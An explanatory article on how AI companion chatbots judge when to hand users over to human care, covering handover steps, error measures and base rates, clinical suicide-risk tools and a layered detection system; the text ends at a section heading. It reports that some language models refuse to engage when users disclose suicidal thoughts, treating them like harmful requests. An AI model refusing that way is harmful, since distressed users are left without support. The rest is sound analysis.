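# How well AI companions judge when to hand a user over to human care

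## What a handover is and how its errors are counted

AI companions are chatbots that people use for emotional support or company. Some companies build them for that purpose or for therapy, but many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Two thirds of those had used a general assistant. Users' problems range from ordinary low mood to self-harm, psychosis and thoughts of suicide. A chatbot cannot examine users, prescribe treatment or visit them, so some need human help. A handover is any step that moves a user from the chatbot towards that help, from showing a helpline number to calling emergency services.

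Choosing when to hand a user over is hard, partly because people seldom explain fully what is wrong. In one study of 35 consultations in UK general practices, cited by Peart and colleagues, only four patients raised everything they had meant to discuss, even though all the patients had gone to a doctor for that purpose. Chatbot users may mention signs of trouble only in passing. For example, a student who asks for help with coursework might also mention poor sleep, a lost appetite and missed classes over a long conversation. A support worker would worry about these signs together, even though each is unremarkable on its own.

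At that point the chatbot can carry on with the coursework, ask how the student is doing, or begin a handover. A handover can be a referral, in which the chatbot tells the user whom to contact and the user must act, or a notification, in which the company behind the chatbot alerts another person. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes users' intentions in these conversations as "often genuinely ambiguous" and tests whether its models ask clarifying questions. Asking takes little effort and may settle the matter, but only if the user answers honestly. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation.

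### The ladder of handovers

Handovers differ in how much work they leave to the user and how far they intrude. The two tend to move in opposite directions.

| Step | What the user must do | How intrusive it is |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline card or banner | Read it, pick a service, make the call | Barely; the user can ignore it |
| Urging the user to contact a named person | Begin a hard conversation | Slightly; the user decides what to disclose |
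| Human review | Nothing | Staff read private messages |
| Notifying a contact or clinician | Respond when that person gets in touch | Someone else learns that the user may be at risk |
| Emergency services | Nothing, and refusal may not be possible | Strangers, sometimes police, arrive in person |

The lowest step on Claude's website is a banner triggered by a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations. The classifier reacts to possible suicidal thoughts and also to fiction about suicide or self-harm, so a novelist will see the banner too. That is tolerable because the banner is so easy to dismiss. It offers helplines and, according to Anthropic, a digital safety plan, which is a short personal plan for when suicidal thoughts come up. Any further step is up to the user, who may be exhausted or ashamed, or may avoid helplines altogether.

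ChatGPT has a feature that covers the next three steps. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that the company may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact first. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way.

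The arrangement has gaps at each step. It is opt-in, so the company has nobody to notify if the user hasn't named a contact. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporters created a new account and saw no mention of the feature, which was also missing from voice mode. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the reviewers as a tiny group that cannot keep up with the material. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, says the feature is not an emergency service or a crisis response system.

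Handovers to clinicians or emergency services happen mostly with chatbots that companies build for mental health. Sona is one of these, and its maker ran the study that Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) published as *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. Alerts went to a team of clinicians, who first tried to reach the user 11.5 minutes later on average. They reached 73 of the 172 people who triggered alerts in the study's second phase. A clinician judged one of them to be in acute danger, with current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. This participant had not answered calls, emails or texts after a first alert. A month later, after a second alert, the participant replied by text but declined to make a safety plan, and the emergency contact did not pick up. The clinician then asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Police spoke in person to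 the participant, who denied any suicidal intent and was not taken to hospital.

General assistants had not gone nearly this far. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no leading AI developer that, as of early 2026, sent self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. OpenAI had cited privacy as its reason for not involving the police. Safety is another argument against involving them, since people from minority groups at higher risk of police violence may have good reason to fear a welfare check.

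Because the steps differ so much, "handed over" or "not handed over" is a crude way to score a response. A person with a suicide plan for tonight who receives only a helpline card has been handed over, but inadequately. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), psychologists sorted responses into proper escalation, under-escalation, over-escalation and outright failure. In medicine, under-escalation and over-escalation are called under-triage and over-triage, which mean recommending less urgent or more urgent care than the case warrants. Anyone who claims that a system "catches" people at risk needs to state which step counts as catching them.

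### In crisis now, or at risk later

People who discuss suicide risk often conflate whether someone is in crisis now with whether they will attempt suicide later. The signs of a current crisis are relatively concrete. An expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology listed threats of suicide, looking for ways to do it, and talking or writing about death as acute warning signs that call for immediate help. It put hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep or mood in a broader set, for which it advised contacting a mental health professional.

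Forecasting whether someone will die by suicide is a different and much harder task. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. So a clinician can be right to call someone high-risk and still expect that person to live.

Peart and colleagues cite a figure that shows how the two questions get confused. Among 1,538 people who died by suicide within 12 months of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. These judgements were poor forecasts of death within the year, since they identified only about one in eight of those who died. They may often have been correct on the day of the appointment, though, because people can deteriorate afterwards. The figure also covers only people who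 died, so it doesn't show how many patients the same staff rated low-risk who came to no harm.

Chatbot evaluations almost always address the first question, whether the system recognises a present crisis. Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's alert system on a benchmark of written dialogues and got excellent results. It raised an alert on all 58 dialogues that clinical experts had labelled as showing ongoing, active suicidal thoughts, and on only 2 of the 309 comparison dialogues. The test could not measure how well alerts predict later attempts, because the experts judged the text and there was no patient to follow up. The comparison group also left out dialogues with weaker warning signs, the ambiguous cases where a chatbot most needs help.

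### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Whichever question a system addresses, someone must supply a reference label for each case, the judgement or outcome that determines whether the system's decision was right. Each case then falls into one of four boxes, depending on the decision and the label. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the mental health chatbot Ash, gives a small real example. Most of its authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. The audit tested an LLM judge, a large language model that scores another model's conversations. The researchers drew 600 real conversations at random, and clinicians who did not know the judge's verdicts decided which ones contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

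| | Clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content | Clinicians found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 6 (correct flags) | 5 (false alarms) |
| Judge did not flag it | 0 (missed cases) | 589 (correctly left alone) |

Four measures come straight from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of people who need a handover whom the system flags, here 6 of 6, or 100%.
- Specificity is the share of people who do not need one whom the system leaves alone, here 589 of 594, or 99.2%.
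- Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who truly belong in the flagged group, here 6 of 11, or 54.5%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who truly needed nothing, here 589 of 589, or 100%.

The perfect sensitivity is based on only six conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100%. A judge that misses a third of cases could have produced the same result. The PPV is only middling because Stamatis and colleagues deliberately set the judge to over-flag, knowing clinicians would check its output.

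The likelihood ratio of a flag is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. For the Ash judge that is 100% divided by 0.84%, so a flag was about 119 times as likely on a conversation with risk content as on one without. For systems that give a score instead of a yes or no, the area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person who needs a handover scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect, and 0.8 means the system ranks 80 of 100 such pairs correctly. Calibration is how closely estimated risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated system, about one in ten of the cases scored 10% prove positive. A system can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. If it gave each of Litman's hundred high-risk people a 50% chance of dying by suicide, it might still rank them all above everyone else, but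 it would overstate their risk more than tenfold.

None of these numbers means much until it is clear what the reference label was. The Sona study happens to show this with a single set of alerts. Clinicians completed 71 assessments after alerts, using a short screening questionnaire that asks about recent suicidal thoughts and any past attempt, and then about thoughts of suicide "right now". Forty-one of the 71 were positive on the broader questions, which makes a PPV of 58% for suicidal thoughts or history. One of the 71 was positive for a present crisis, which makes a PPV of about 1%. (Both figures leave out the many people whom the clinicians never reached, and they may have been worse off or better.)

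The error rate also depends on whether a study scores whole conversations or individual turns. Areias and colleagues, most of whom work at Sword Health, the company whose safety system they were testing, found a sensitivity of 92% for whole conversations and 57% for individual turns. The system usually flagged the risk at some point in the conversation, but in about a fifth of the unsafe conversations it did so two or more turns later than the psychologists.

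### A million users

PPV causes the most trouble in practice because it depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the monitored population. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. In a million users, that is about 1,500 people with such indicators and 998,500 without them.

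A detector with the Sword Health system's 92% sensitivity would catch 1,380 of the 1,500 and miss 120. The number of false alarms then depends entirely on its specificity. The table compares a specificity of 99%, close to what the Ash judge achieved, with the 85% that Areias and colleagues measured.

| Per million users | Specificity 99% | Specificity 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,380 | 1,380 |
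| Missed cases | 120 | 120 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 149,775 |
| PPV | 12.1% | 0.9% |

The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

Multiplying the odds before a flag by the likelihood ratio gives the same answer with less arithmetic. Before any flag, the odds that a given user is one of the 1,500 are about 1 to 666. At 99% specificity the likelihood ratio is 92, which raises the odds to roughly 1 to 7. At 85% specificity the ratio is only about 6, so the odds after a flag are below 1 to 100.

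Other measures barely show this collapse. For a detector with one fixed cut-off, the area under the curve equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it falls only from 0.955 to 0.885 while false alarms increase fifteenfold. Negative predictive value is even less useful here because it exceeds 99.98% for both detectors, and a system that never flagged anyone would score 99.85%.

In the test by Areias and colleagues, the PPV was as high as 92% because 264 of the 400 synthetic conversations were unsafe, a base rate of 66%. The 85% specificity is probably too low an estimate for everyday conversations. The safe conversations in the test were based on real mental health narratives, which made them harder to distinguish from risky ones than ordinary requests would be. The figure also pools self-harm with threats to others, and the study recorded no false alarms for self-harm. But even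 the Ash judge, which had 99.2% specificity on real conversations, would reach a PPV of only about 15% at OpenAI's base rate.

Whether a PPV of 12% is acceptable depends on the step of the ladder. It is probably fine for showing a helpline card, but a system that contacted relatives would send nearly 10,000 mistaken messages per million users every week. This is the practical case for putting human review before notification. If we assume, for illustration, that reviewers judged nine in ten cases correctly in both groups, and that their errors were independent of the detector's, they would pass on 1,242 true cases and about 1,000 false ones, raising PPV to 55%. They would also miss another 138 true cases and have to read more than 11,000 people's conversations. At ChatGPT's scale that labour would be enormous. NPR estimated that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm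 with ChatGPT. If they make up 0.15% of users, ChatGPT has at least 667 million users, and a detector with 99% specificity would raise more than six million false alarms a week.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, using the terms "precision" for PPV and "recall" for sensitivity. The company wrote that to get useful recall, "we have to tolerate some false positives". It compared the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Where to set the cut-off is a separate decision that depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

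The same footnote is a reason to treat the 0.15% with care. OpenAI had to use a detector to produce it, and a detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would give a prevalence of 0.1% in a population with no cases. The company published no error rates with the estimate and warned that its figures might change materially as its methods matured. Its figures also overlap. Besides the suicide figure for users, it reported explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of weekly users. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit indicators, so it would leave out someone like the student with the missed classes, and the share of users who need some kind of handover is presumably larger.

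A direct replacement for OpenAI's figures has been slow to appear, and NPR's September 2026 estimate still relied on those from the previous autumn. The closest independent work is *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (2026), by McBain, Zhang and colleagues, who ran a classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They measured talk about mental health, which is far broader than suicidality, and they counted conversations, whereas OpenAI counted users. The share was 0.21% under a strict definition, which required a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% under a loose one, which included any conversation that touched on mental health. The loose figure looks unreliable because the classifier's specificity was 95%. If that held across the whole collection, false positives alone could account for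 about 5% of conversations.

Base rates vary at least as much between products. Clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in 1.0% of the random Ash conversations. The second phase of the Sona study admitted only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, and 20.5% of them reported some thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves in the previous two weeks. A detector with 92% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV of about 48% at the Ash rate and 96% at the Sona rate, compared with 12% among ChatGPT's users.

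## How well clinical tools predict suicide and self-harm

Clinical researchers have the long-term follow-up that chatbot evaluations lack. Since the 1960s they have tested questionnaires, biological tests and statistical scores on patients, waited months or years, and counted how many self-harmed or died by suicide. Most of these patients had a psychiatric illness or a recent episode of self-harm, so both outcomes were far more common than among the general public. A company that wanted its chatbot to forecast suicide would start with a lower base rate and usually less information.

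### Questionnaires and scales

*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2018) pooled 70 studies in which researchers used a scale or test to label some patients high-risk and then followed everyone up. Of the patients labelled high-risk, 5.5% died by suicide and 26.3% self-harmed.

The self-harm figure makes the tools look more useful than they are. In the 16 evaluations with the lowest risk of bias, the PPV was 16.1%. About 16.3% of people treated in hospital for self-harm harm themselves again within a year, so a high-risk label in these evaluations added almost no information. Newer scales, built by statistical modelling, had a PPV of 38.7%, but most of those evaluations had a high risk of bias. Long follow-up and patients at unusually high risk can also raise a tool's PPV. The best biological test for suicide, which measures a chemical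 in spinal fluid, had a PPV of 21.1%. In the small studies of that test, an average of 17% of all patients died by suicide, compared with about 0.5% of psychiatric inpatients in the year after discharge.

Even with a much more accurate questionnaire, most flags would still be wrong, because suicide is rare. Carter and colleagues repeat a calculation that the psychiatrist A. D. Pokorny published in 1983 about an imaginary test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In his unit, about 500 of every 100,000 inpatients died by suicide each year. The test would flag 495 of those 500, but also 995 of the 99,500 who survived, so two thirds of its flags would be wrong. With a more realistic sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 90%, the share of flags that are correct (the PPV) drops to about 2%.

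The Swedish agency for health technology assessment wanted to know whether any existing instrument was good enough to use. For that review, Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues (2017), in *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*, set a deliberately low bar of more than 80% sensitivity and more than 50% specificity. They threw out 14 of 35 studies for bias, which left 15 instruments, and none of them passed. These are some of the better-known ones:

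| Instrument | Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck Hopelessness Scale | Suicide | 89% | 42% |
| Scale for Suicide Ideation, worst point | Suicide | 80% | 78% |
| Suicide question in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire | Suicide | 80% | 70% |
| Manchester Self-Harm Rule | Suicide attempt | 97% | 20% |
| SAD PERSONS Scale | Suicide attempt | 15% | 97% |

Two of these, the worst-point scale and the PHQ-9 question, narrowly failed because their sensitivity was 80% and the threshold was "more than 80%". Their confidence intervals run from the 60s to the low 90s, so the true sensitivity of either might be above the threshold. The other three illustrate the usual trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. The Manchester rule flags nearly every patient, including nearly all who later make an attempt. About 32% of the patients in its studies had a later attempt, and the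 share among those it flagged works out at about 36%.

*Tools to Detect Risk of Death by Suicide* (2022) reviews 30 studies in adults and reports the results as likelihood ratios. For most instruments, a positive result at most doubled the odds of suicide and a negative result at most halved them. A few did much better in emergency departments, psychiatric wards and prisons. The screening version of the C-SSRS had a likelihood ratio of 10.3 for suicide in the three months after patients left an emergency department. That is high for this field, but suicide is rare. If one patient in 1,000 died by suicide in those three months, a positive screen would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 1%.

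### What people had said about suicide

Most of these tools include questions about suicidal thoughts, which are also the main sign of risk a chatbot can detect in text. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) examined how well such thoughts alone predict suicide, combining 71 studies of 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. Only 41% of those who died had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. In non-psychiatric settings such as general practice, the military and prisons, the figure was 22%.

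So nearly four in five people who died in those settings had given no such sign at the assessment. Some may have hidden suicidal thoughts, and others probably had none yet. Such thoughts come and go over short periods, but the cohort studies assessed people once and then followed them for nine years on average. McHugh and colleagues leave open whether assessments closer to a death would predict it better.

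People who voice suicidal thoughts have about 3.4 times the odds of later suicide that other people have. Even so, only 1.7% of them died by suicide during follow-up, and the figure was 0.3% among those seen outside psychiatric settings. Suicide plans were more strongly linked to later suicide, with an odds ratio of 8.5, but that figure comes from just four studies.

### The Columbia scale

The C-SSRS, or Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, is one of the most widely used instruments for asking about suicide. Its central part grades the severity of suicidal thoughts from 1 to 5:

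1. a wish to be dead
2. general thoughts of suicide
3. thoughts that include a possible method
4. thoughts with some intent to act
5. intent with a specific plan

The full version also rates how intense the thoughts are, including how often they come and how well the person can control them. It records past behaviour as well, including attempts, attempts that the person or someone else stopped, and preparations for an attempt. The short screening version keeps the severity grades and the questions about behaviour.

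*Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts* (Daray, Grendas and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies that followed people up after a C-SSRS assessment. Past suicidal behaviour was the strongest predictor in the main results, with an odds ratio of 3.14 for a later non-fatal attempt. Each extra point of severity multiplied the odds by 1.46. If that increase is the same at every step of the scale, someone at level 5 has about 4.5 times the odds of someone at level 1.

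The evidence is stronger for severity than for past behaviour. The severity result comes from 17 studies that broadly agree, and the usual statistical test found no sign of publication bias. The result for past behaviour comes from eight studies that disagree widely, and the same test suggested that weak results had gone unpublished. Only two studies looked at deaths. Four of the ten authors receive royalties from commercial use of the scale.

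A risk factor with an odds ratio of 3.14 has a solid association with the outcome but still predicts it poorly. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 emergency patients, 200 have a history of suicidal behaviour, and 5% of the other 800 (40 people) attempt suicide over the next year. Multiplying their odds by 3.14 gives a risk of about 14% for the 200 with a history, or 28 people. A clinician who predicted an attempt for every patient with a history would be wrong about 172 of those 200, and would miss 40 of the 68 patients who made an attempt.

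The odds ratio compares the average risk in two groups, which can differ considerably even when most people in both come to no harm. Predicting which individuals will come to harm requires a much larger odds ratio. For example, a test that identified 80% of people who later attempted suicide and wrongly flagged only 10% of everyone else would have an odds ratio of 36.

Daray and colleagues did not pool sensitivity and specificity because the studies had followed people for very different lengths of time. That is a fair statistical reason, but the resulting analysis can't be used to estimate how many people a given cut-off would miss. It does support the claim that higher scores go with higher risk. Daray and colleagues advise clinicians not to rely on the scale alone.

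The C-SSRS can still be useful for handovers, which often depend on how serious someone's thoughts are now. Daray and colleagues cite evidence that services using the scale make fewer unnecessary emergency referrals, because they refer people with a plan or intent rather than everyone who has had a passing thought of death.

### Machine learning on health records

Over the past decade, researchers have tried to improve on the questionnaires with algorithms that analyze medical records, insurance claims and national registries. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 such studies, covering 35 million records and about 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% depending on the outcome and the type of study, and specificity from 91% to 95%. The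 area under the curve was between 0.69 and 0.93.

The highest figures in those ranges, 82% and 0.93, both come from case-control studies of self-harm, which compare people already known to have self-harmed with people who haven't. That design tends to overstate accuracy. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients as a real service would have to, sensitivity was 45% or 46% for every outcome, so the algorithms rated more than half of the people who later self-harmed or died as low-risk.

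Likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, so Spittal and colleagues calculated what a ratio of 10 would mean in different populations. They did the same for a ratio of 50, which is far above any of their pooled results.

| Outcome and population | Base rate over one year | PPV at a ratio of 10 | PPV at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide, after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
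| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm, after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

The 17% can be worked out from a group of 10,000 people who have just had hospital treatment for self-harm. At a base rate of 2%, 200 of them will die by suicide within the year and 9,800 will not. An algorithm with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which is a likelihood ratio of 10, flags 100 of the 200 who will die and 490 of the 9,800 who won't. So 100 of its 590 flags, or 17%, are correct. The algorithm would have the same sensitivity and specificity in the general population, but only one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, so almost all of its flags would be false alarms.

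The 66% refers to repeat self-harm over a whole year, not to suicide. Clinicians mostly want to know about the next few days or weeks. Fewer people will have come to harm in that time, so the PPV is lower. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, for example, the rate of self-harm is 6.5% over a year but 2.1% over four weeks.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms do no better than the old scales. In cohort studies the PPV for suicide was 6%, almost the same as the 5.5% that Carter and colleagues found, although the patients and follow-up periods differ. The underlying research is also weak, because only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. More complex models may not help. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) report in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* that adding complexity and detailed timing did not improve predictions from health records.

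Four researchers, including Carter and Spittal, worked on both of these big reviews, so the two shouldn't count as independent. But Runeson's Swedish team and McHugh's mostly Sydney-based team reached similar conclusions from different sets of studies.

### The dispute over risk scores

Because of this record, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, told clinicians in 2022 not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It also told them not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk for any of these purposes. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) repeats these rules and calls the continued use of fixed risk categories "unacceptable". It applies to all mental health practitioners in England, including those in private practice and charities.

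NHS England wants practitioners to talk with the person about their needs and safety instead. One of its examples is a man who attempted suicide after his business failed. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden. His brother, exercise and hopes for a new business help keep him safe. He and his practitioner write a safety plan around these facts and revise it as things change, without needing to estimate the probability that he will die.

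The guidance relies heavily on what it calls the "low-risk paradox". Among people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services, staff had rated four in five as low-risk or no risk at their last contact. Like the 88% that Peart and colleagues cite, this figure leaves out the low-risk patients who lived, so it is weaker evidence against scores than it sounds. In the worked example above, the algorithm had not flagged half of the 200 people who died, yet the death rate was 17% in the flagged group and about 1% in the rest. A tool can separate people that well and still leave many deaths in the low-risk group because that group is so large. The paradox is a good reason not to send someone home based on a low score, but it doesn't show that the scores are uninformative.

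Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), who defend prediction, argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that much of the criticism is aimed at the crude practice of sorting patients into high and low risk. They would instead have a tool estimate each person's risk as a probability, and let the clinical situation determine how high it must be to call for action. They also think critics focus too much on positive predictive value (PPV).

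Both camps can cite a 2018 study by Greg Simon and colleagues, whose model used the health records of American patients who had seen a mental health specialist. Spittal and colleagues report that the top 5% of risk scores accounted for 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. This would be useful to a health service with a limited number of outreach workers. But only about three in 1,000 of those flagged died by suicide in that time, and the other 52% of suicides were among people below the cut-off.

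The two sides disagree less than they seem to once the kind of help is specified. Carter and colleagues firmly oppose using scores to allocate care, but they accept that the PPV a tool needs depends on what happens to the people it flags. They would want a very high PPV for involuntary hospital admission, and would accept a lower one for a short, effective treatment that is unlikely to harm people who didn't need it. Seyedsalehi and Fazel's point about context supports much the same conclusion.

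Whether to ration the gentler kinds of help by score is still disputed. Carter and colleagues would rather offer cheap, low-risk treatments to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm. They seem to be right when the help is cheap, because using a score could only exclude people. The case for scores is strongest for help that does little harm when given to the wrong person but takes too much staff time to offer to everyone. Whether using a score is cost-effective then depends on the cut-off.

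### REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs' REACH VET programme screens patients' records nationwide every month for suicide risk, using an algorithm that Ronald Kessler and colleagues described in 2017. The inputs include diagnoses, medication, use of health services and past suicide attempts. Each facility gets a list of the patients in its top 0.1% of risk. A coordinator alerts each patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's treatment and contacts them to offer more support, such as a safety plan or closer monitoring of stressful events. A false alarm takes up some staff time and may mean an unexpected phone call for the veteran.

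*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in early work on the REACH VET model, the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the rate of veterans' health patients overall. That group would still account for only about 3% of suicides. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (2025) puts the share of suicide deaths that the model missed at 98.1%. The share is so high largely because the model is set to flag so few people. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* tested four additional predictors for veterans with legal troubles, including a positive screen on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), and found no improvement.

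The outreach appears to do some good. McCarthy and colleagues, who worked for the department or its research partners, compared flagged veterans with those just below the cut-off, before and after the programme began. Flagged veterans completed slightly more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions. Among those without a recent safety plan, the share who got a new one rose by about eight percentage points more than it otherwise would have. The share with a documented suicide attempt fell by an extra five points, but this result needs caution because the extra fall was only two points without adjustment for age and sex, and the veterans were not randomly assigned. By the end of 2018, staff were reaching only about six in ten people on the list.

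The programme has not been shown to prevent deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed a larger group for up to two years and found no link between the programme and deaths from suicide or any other cause. At two years, the estimate for suicide was compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. They had 266,246 observations, so the study could have missed a worthwhile reduction in deaths.

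### A chatbot that sees only text

A chatbot has few of the inputs that REACH VET uses. A past suicide attempt comes up only if the user mentions it or the chatbot asks, and a user who wants help with insomnia may never mention an attempt from ten years ago. Expressed suicidal thoughts are easier to detect, but outside psychiatric settings they preceded only about one in five suicides in the studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled.

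Frequent contact could make up for some of this, because a chatbot that someone talks to every night has many more chances to detect a change than a clinic that gives them one questionnaire. The 53 studies in Spittal's review drew mainly on health records, insurance claims and registries, so they don't show whether nightly conversations would predict better.

The low base rate is a bigger obstacle. Among a million users with the general population's suicide rate, about 100 will die by suicide in a year. An algorithm as good as those in the table would flag 50 of them, along with about 50,000 other people. A company should therefore not use a forecast of this quality to alert relatives or send the police. Current signs of suicidal planning are more common than deaths, so a detector for present crises can reach a far better PPV than a forecast of suicide deaths.

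A chatbot maker following the British position wouldn't use a risk score to decide which users hear about human help. It also wouldn't treat a user as safe just because they haven't mentioned suicide, or because they deny suicidal thoughts when asked. NHS England tells practitioners not to take such denials at face value. The maker's chatbot would ask any distressed user what is wrong and what would help, and would offer a referral freely.

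This approach is hard for a chatbot to follow. NICE expects a mental health professional to assess a person's needs, so a chatbot would have to either refer a great many people to services that may be full or do part of the assessment itself, which is not how the guideline was meant to be used. NHS England's rejection of forecasts does not prevent an urgent response in an emergency. It still tells practitioners to act when there is an immediate risk to life, and to share information without consent if they must. A chatbot that responds urgently when a user discloses a plan for tonight is acting on that disclosure rather than on a forecast.

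Defenders of prediction would let a company do more with a score, such as deciding which conversations human reviewers read first or which users get a friendly check-in the next day, with a different cut-off for each step. But Seyedsalehi and Fazel's argument depends on good calibration, which a company can check only by finding out what later happened to its users. The Department of Veterans Affairs can look up its patients in national death records, but a chatbot company often has little more than an email address to identify a user.

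## How a chatbot detects risk in a conversation

A chatbot that cannot forecast suicide can still check the user's messages for signs of a current crisis. Some companies divide this job among several models. Areias and colleagues describe in detail one such system, which they built at Sword Health to work alongside another company's ordinary conversational model.

### One message through four layers

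The student who missed classes might get help with an essay all evening and then write, "Skip the conclusion, I won't be needing it." This could mean that the student has dropped the course or is thinking about suicide.

The conversational model, which writes the replies, receives this message along with the rest of the conversation. It could infer the second meaning unaided, but it could also miss it. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on messages that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risky replies mostly overlooked the disclosure, but some were refusals to engage. In the models whose inner workings the study examined, these refusals may share a mechanism with refusals of harmful requests, so a person asking for help may get the response meant for someone asking for something dangerous. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards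 become less reliable in long conversations, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026).

Sword's second layer is a classifier small enough to run on every message. It receives the student's latest message and all the earlier ones, and labels the latest as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk to others. Areias and colleagues made the classifier over-sensitive because a flag at this stage has no effect on the user.

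Flagged messages go to a slower check called the pass-gate, where a large language model, GPT-5-chat, uses written instructions to decide whether the conversation shows a current risk. The student's message is ambiguous, so the pass-gate should call for a clarifying question.

If the pass-gate confirms a risk, the system adds a protocol to the conversational model's instructions before it replies. Under the self-harm protocol, the model should acknowledge what the user has disclosed, express concern openly, point to a crisis service if danger seems imminent, and keep talking. SonderMind (2026), another mental health company, uses a blunter method, which it calls a "static block", for high-risk situations. In milder cases, its system shows resources and lets the conversation continue.

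| Layer in Sword's system | What it receives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational model | The whole conversation | Overlooks the disclosure, or refuses to engage |
| Classifier | Each user message and the earlier ones | Misses hints, or flags harmless remarks |
| Pass-gate | Flagged messages and their context | Dismisses a real risk |
| Protocol | The type of risk that the pass-gate confirmed | Never starts if an earlier layer missed the risk |

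The pass-gate can cancel a flag but can't add one, so it raises specificity but can lower sensitivity. Areias and colleagues tested it on single, human-written messages. On messages from Aegis, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, the classifier alone had 88.8% sensitivity and 90.0% specificity. Adding the pass-gate lowered sensitivity by about one point and raised specificity to 98.4%, removing roughly five in six false alarms. On Reddit posts about mental health, it removed only about one in five.

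If the classifier misses a risk, the conversational model may still respond well. In the Ash audit by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians found 80 risky conversations that the classifier had missed, and the conversational model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

### Metaphors, past events and codes

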